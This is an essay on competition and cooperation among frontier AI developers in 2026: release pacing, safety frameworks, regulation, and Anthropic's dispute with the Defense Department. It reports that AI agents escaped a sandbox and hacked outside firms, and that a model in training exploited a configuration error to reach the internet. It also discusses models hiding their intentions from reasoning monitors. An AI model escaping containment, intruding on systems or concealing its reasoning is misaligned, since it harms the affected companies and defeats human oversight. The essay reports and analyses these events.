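Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. All three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and published the letter on 8 October. They feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking freely, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing.

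OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter's recommendations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI as saying it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI gave no details of what the three researchers had done, saying it usually keeps employment matters private.

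Neither account has much public evidence. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the dismissals, since a company that opens its systems to outsiders needs rules about what staff can share. Before he was dismissed, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so, which suggests OpenAI had tolerated his criticism until then. But OpenAI has not explained what made this breach so serious, and if Korbak's account is right, it did not fully explain it to him either. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history.

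Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. METR and Redwood published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring flaws two weeks later, but they had done that work in the summer, so the summary doesn't show whether OpenAI became less open after the dismissals.

Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, OpenAI employees now have grounds to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce that hesitation. A published report from an independent investigation would help outsiders judge the dismissals, and it could omit the sensitive information at issue.

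## Deployment pace and rivals' releases

Model releases are public, while outsiders see a developer's safety work only if the company gives them access. Each release pressures competitors to release a model of their own. A delay might relieve that pressure if competitors notice it and believe it is real.

### Public release and internal use

Deployment pace covers use inside the company as well as public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers can use it too. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

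A company can release models slowly while developing them quickly. Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release for four months in 2026 but had access to them throughout. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a developer uses a withheld model to build the next one, keeping it from customers may even lengthen the developer's lead. Rivals who see no release could mistake this for slower development.

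On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### Two doctrines of release

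OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of steadily stronger models instead of saving up one large jump. People, companies and governments can then adapt in small steps, and the developer learns from misuse that its own tests didn't predict. Altman still used this reasoning to argue for going slower after the July incident, when he said that OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

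Anthropic says it limits releases so that dangerous capabilities don't reach the public before working safeguards do. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the company's pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the launch, although competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a large investment round, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

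The doctrines differ mainly in how they deal with mistakes. OpenAI's approach relies on learning from small early harms, which works for scams or bad advice but not for an irreversible disaster. Anthropic's approach prevents such a disaster only if its tests can find the danger. It also lets capability build up out of public view, so the release may be a bigger shock.

Both companies have sometimes acted more like the other, and some of OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models fit Anthropic's doctrine better than its own. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI planned to offer Astra to a limited group first and warned that the extra safeguards might sometimes block legitimate work. It later withheld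 GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

Anthropic has often released models at the frontier. Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable AI on the market when it came out in March 2024. Amodei told TIME that finding out the real dangers of AI is "an empirical question", which requires building and studying powerful systems. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company released two more models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares.

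These releases don't strictly break Anthropic's doctrine, because the company had promised adequate safeguards, not a slow pace. However, on 30 November it paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Either its next models are considerably more dangerous than those released on 9 November, or three weeks earlier it had accepted weaker detection than it now requires.

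### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer is careful, the public may end up with a dangerous model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several people can each act alone and one person's mistake is enough to cause harm.

Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release. Each tests its model honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This probability is the same as in the earlier example about open weights, but here no developer is reckless or trying to undercut the others.

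Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should defer more to the group. If the five developers released such models only when most of them agreed that it was safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.9%. This would be difficult to arrange, because companies that compete for the same customers would have to show one another their test results and accept being outvoted.

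The 41% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which they often aren't. If all five developers rely on the same imperfect test, they make the same mistakes. The chance of any release then falls to 10%, but whenever one developer releases, all five do. Shared methods are therefore safer if the first release does most of the damage, but more dangerous if each release does more harm than the last.

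Developers' release decisions are also not independent when they react to one another. Suppose that once any developer has released, each one that had held back has a 50% chance of following. The chance of at least one release is still 41%, but the expected number of releases rises from 0.5 to about 1.3.

Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of misjudging the danger and a fifth has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one release is 43%. If the four careful developers never made a mistake, it would fall to 30%. Halving the fifth developer's error rate would lower it almost as much, to 31%. So a careful company may do more good by helping its least careful rival with testing than by perfecting its own.

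### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A developer's safety framework sets out in public which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. These rules can make the developer more or less likely to follow a careless rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

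Under the framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

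These conditions prevent OpenAI from secretly weakening its safeguards or becoming the least careful developer. But suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. The last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to just above 3. If other companies adopted the same clause, they could do the same, and the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them. The main protection is the judgment that overall risk won't rise much, which OpenAI makes itself, though the Safety and Security Committee can reverse it.

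Rivals' releases can also influence OpenAI without this clause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A rival's careless release could therefore make safeguards that would otherwise fall short look sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this happens.

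OpenAI has already had difficulty applying its framework's rules for Critical models. These rules require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and it introduced new safeguards over the following weeks. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards, because it had not updated the framework since April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

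Not For Private Gain also points to a shorter document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this framework, but it doesn't include the promise to halt development at Critical capability. Rivals therefore can't rely on that promise as much as on the rules in the framework.

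Anthropic changed its own framework more openly. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whether or not it was ahead of its competitors. In the third version, published in February 2026, it limited this commitment to times when it has a significant lead. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead.

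Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The race model partly supports this, since a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But under the new rule, how long Anthropic waits depends on its closest rival. If Anthropic is two months ahead and a safety problem takes four months to solve, the commitment covers only half the work. Leading developers are also so close together that each might sincerely believe another is ahead, in which case the rule would not require Anthropic to delay at all.

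OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses both allow a company to relax its precautions if a rival is careless or catches up, but neither requires it to become more careful if a rival does. In an assurance game, a promise to be careful as long as the others are is more useful. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

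### The pauses and delays of 2026

Google kept releasing models rapidly in the autumn, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its own successors. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work but continued the rest.

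| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release; kept its largest planned run on hold | Help Net Security |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted its largest training run | Business Standard |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | OpenAI |
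| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 | Tech Trenches |
| September | OpenAI | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models | Freedom Bunker |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Tech Trenches |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a training delay of at least six weeks, a 14-day waiting rule and a hold on general releases of new frontier models | Lotz |

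OpenAI's pauses followed failures. The August pause came after the July incident and the first evidence of Astra's hacking ability. According to OpenAI, a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access, despite the barriers the company had built since July.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It says no incident prompted the delay, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

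Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. Anthropic's October filing to investors had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business. The blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded evaluators should be better able to check any future delay.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The company calls this rule an experiment and decides for itself which research is exempt, though much research improves both safety and capability.

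### Does one developer's restraint slow the others?

In the Chicago researchers' model, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so, but real cases are less encouraging.

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, and Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic had about 50 employees at the time, and OpenAI may not have known what Anthropic was holding back. The episode therefore shows that private restraint doesn't stop a rival, but it provides little evidence about the effect of public restraint.

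OpenAI's August pause is a better test because OpenAI announced it. Over the next three months, Anthropic released three models and Google released four, and Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's delay in November came closest to a matching response, but Amodei did not present it as a response to OpenAI, and the two companies had a common reason to worry. After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Both companies might have slowed down even if neither had paid attention to the other.

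Written safety policies have spread more easily than delays in releasing models. According to TIME, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and Anthropic has since weakened the most distinctive promise in its own framework.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. It stated that no single developer could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

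The delays may also have been too small to influence anyone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These model forecasts have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that limiting internal use can slow AI progress more than starting one training run later.

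### What the delays cost

Both companies say they lost a lot by holding back. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a company that releases a model late can lose its place in the market even if the delay does little to postpone the arrival of dangerous AI.

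OpenAI has not quantified how much its September pause hurt its competitive position. It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Help Net Security reports that tightening security in OpenAI's research environments caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also expects its teams to pause a suspicious activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so even harmless behaviour will sometimes interrupt research.

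Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, though Tech Trenches cautions that some funds had to buy because a major share index was adding the company at that day's close. Anthropic also lost no immediate revenue, because it was still selling the models it had released three weeks earlier.

If Anthropic gave up little by delaying, the delay is weaker evidence of its sincerity, and rivals have less reason to treat it as a credible commitment. But it would also make cooperation easier. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, giving up less means a higher *b*, the value of being careful alone, so developers would need less trust in one another to be willing to wait.

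## Disputes over regulation and military use

A careful developer loses less by waiting if the law makes its rivals wait too. Developers that say they want more time for safety work therefore have a reason to support the same laws. But their leaders have funded opposing election campaigns, and OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions in a dispute with the US military.

Some of this conflict comes from differences in mission, and some is ordinary business rivalry that companies present as principle. One test is whether a developer took a position knowing it would lose money or the favour of people in power. That loss has to exceed anything the developer gains from its rivals' losses. Suppose a reporting rule would cost Anthropic and a weaker rival $10 million a year each. If the rival drops a product because of the rule, and Anthropic earns an extra $15 million from the rival's former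 customers, Anthropic ends up $5 million ahead. Its support for the rule would then be poor evidence of principle, though a company may still believe in a position that benefits it.

### California's two safety bills

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and pay for outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has much lighter requirements. Companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state.

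| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| xAI | Musk said California should probably pass it | Took no prominent position |

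OpenAI and Meta would have saved money by defeating SB 1047, so the test can't show whether they also objected on principle. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI, but xAI was then a young company trying to catch up, and rules that slowed the leaders might have helped it. xAI has since sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

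Endorsing SB 53 cost Anthropic little money because the company had voluntarily published a safety framework in 2023. But the endorsement lost it favour with the Trump administration, which wanted fewer state rules.

### Federal law and campaign money

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. OpenAI had asked Washington to override state laws, and lobbyists for Meta reportedly supported the ban, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. In 2026 the main federal dispute was still whether a national law should replace state ones. There were also narrower bills, such as one by Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they would welcome a national standard, so their leaders' political donations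 are a better guide than these statements to what they want from it.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded one of them, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, launched a few months later to counter it. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

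| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent funders | Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen | Amodei, other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings up to late October show lower totals. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including about $23 million from Public First. By late October, Public First had spent only about $1 million on the general election, so its own total must include a lot of later spending or money that these filings don't count. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also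 routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the group spend none of it on elections. The condition has limited effect because a donation for a nonprofit's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigning. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after strong objections from OpenAI's employees.

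A donor who expects the resulting laws to help his company is making an investment, so the expense of these donations isn't enough for them to pass the test.

The networks spent $21.3 million of their primary money on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent at least $13 million supporting him. He lost in June. Much of this spending cancelled out, so both networks might have done as well with half as much. But neither could safely cut its budget alone, which makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma.

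### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening officials into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has also argued that calls for safety rules entrench the leading companies.

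The economic argument is sound for any rule with a fixed cost. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.02%. Investors would have a reason to avoid the smaller company, even if its models were just as safe.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller firms and that start-ups were among its most important customers. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold removes most of the burden from companies like the one in the example. For a company at the threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to keep anyone out of an industry where training a model can cost far more. The charge is therefore weak against SB 53, though it would be stronger against a licensing system with expensive tests, particularly if the leading companies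 helped design them.

Exempting small companies is risky because they can also build dangerous models. A threshold based only on revenue would exempt a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

Some proposals would work against the leading companies. If a law limited how fast the most advanced models could improve, as Amodei now wants, companies behind the frontier could catch up. A leader that supports such a limit gives up more than one that supports a reporting rule, unless it expects the limit to hold back its closest rivals too. Sacks and Gomez also have interests here, since Sacks has invested in technology companies and Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make their argument wrong or Anthropic's safety concerns false.

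### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a much better test. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

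Anthropic left open the future use of autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without people. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

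The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who should set the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defence work, or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

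Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also announced the supply chain label, which Anthropic said no American company had received before.

Anthropic passes the test here. Amodei listed the threats in his statement of refusal, so he knew the risk. Anthropic later gave a court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal may also have attracted staff and customers, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic expected to profit from it overall. The refusal is evidence of a commitment to two specific limits, not of a general reluctance to work with the military, since Anthropic's terms already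 allowed offensive cyber operations.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown. It said it had three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), nevertheless allows use "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract would hold the department to current laws and policies even if they later changed.

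Anthropic's two restrictions were broader than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. OpenAI planned to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared employees involved, so it would be able to check compliance at least in part. It argued that this setup made its limits easier to enforce.

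On 2 March OpenAI added language prohibiting the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data. This addressed one of Amodei's main objections, though the word "deliberate" leaves room for argument about intent. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI gained a customer and the administration's goodwill by signing, so the test can't show whether it was sincerely confident in its safeguards or wanted to replace a rival. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and had opposed the label on Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned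 democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

### Support from rivals' employees

Hundreds of employees at competing companies supported Anthropic. They signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same uses that Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 early signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later reached nearly 900.

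The letter accused the department of making each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," it continued (quoted in Reece, 2026). This is the reasoning of the assurance game. But a company deciding whether to refuse needed to know what its rivals' executives would do, and the signatures showed only what employees thought.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. All of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's contract.

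This support did not stop Google from making its own deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that about a thousand people signed a letter of protest and that Google had made it harder for staff to organise since 2018. That year, employees' objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. One company's refusal may therefore only change who does the work, unless its competitors also refuse.

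### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had kept negotiating for a contract after calling Anthropic a security risk.

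A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. It accepted the department's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had given that incident less weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department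 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The appeals ruling increases what a developer could lose by being careful alone. A developer that insists on a safety limit could lose the department's business and also sales to the department's contractors. This lowers *b* in Askell and colleagues' inequality.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained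 that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions the California court described. The military had nevertheless used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

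## Cooperation that has already taken place

In the same year that their leaders paid for opposing election campaigns, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged information about threats to their models and discussed founding a standards body together. The table lists the main ways frontier developers have cooperated, ranked by how much a participant usually has to give up.

| Form of cooperation | Example | What a participant gives up or risks |
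|---|---|---|
| Joint statements | A call to upgrade encryption (December 2026) | Almost nothing |
| Common standards | A shared protocol for AI agents (from 2024) | Control over its own design |
| Threat information | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement (March 2025) | Revealing its weaknesses to rivals |
| Testing each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic (summer 2025) | Public criticism from a competitor |
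| Outside auditors | The White House Accord (September 2026) | Confidentiality, and perhaps a delayed release |

The terms can change this order. A company that chooses its own auditor and shows it very little may give up less than one that lets a rival test its models.

### Statements and technical standards

Signing a statement rarely obliges a company to change what it does. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others published a warning about AI-driven cyberattacks, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies backed the US government's advice to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. AI companies had told the government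 about discoveries that affect some current encryption. The December statement was unusually practical because it recommended published standards that any organisation could adopt.

On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for developing AI responsibly. They came out of confidential talks that King Charles III helped convene. The Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the launch. One principle is that humans must always control the technology. Companies with different aims can easily accept a principle this general because they can still disagree about what it forbids.

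In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 other researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a joint paper on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People can read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch a system that is planning to misbehave. The researchers warned that developers could easily lose this ability, for example by training models in ways that teach them to hide their intentions, or by adopting designs that reason without words. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

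If wordless reasoning turned out to be cheaper, a developer that followed this advice and refused to use it could fall behind one that used it. The paper didn't commit any company to refusing wordless reasoning, so it is better evidence of agreement among researchers than among their employers. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, were among its authors.

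Companies have gone further with technical standards for AI agents, which need to connect to outside data and software, such as a customer's files or calendar. Anthropic published a common method for doing this, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google soon followed. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation for agent standards, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

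In its 2019 summary of Askell and colleagues' paper, OpenAI used USB connectors to illustrate this kind of cooperation. A manufacturer gains little by departing from the USB standard, because its product would no longer fit most devices. A developer whose agents couldn't connect to its customers' software would have the same problem. But a connection standard is mainly a commercial convenience, and it counts as cooperation in the sense used here only if it also makes agents safer. Easier connections can instead give a hijacked agent more systems to damage.

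### Sharing information about threats

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. By June 2026 it also included Amazon and Meta, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). SpaceX and the Chinese developers were not members.

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as flaws in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum had spent about a year settling the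 agreement's scope and legal protections.

About a year after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum had used the exchange to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and it planned to try sharing with non-member developers. It didn't publish how often members shared information or identify an attack that sharing had prevented, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the agreement has made. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

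Sharing information about dangerous capabilities probably hurts members' competitive position the most, because a developer that warns its rivals about a new capability also tells them how advanced its own work is.

The companies also use the Forum to protect their business. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to coordinate efforts to detect Chinese copying of their models. US officials estimated that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also have a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. This cooperation among three rivals is also an attempt to constrain other companies, some of which would call it conflict.

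### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025). According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, so the results describe the models' own tendencies rather than what ordinary users would have encountered.

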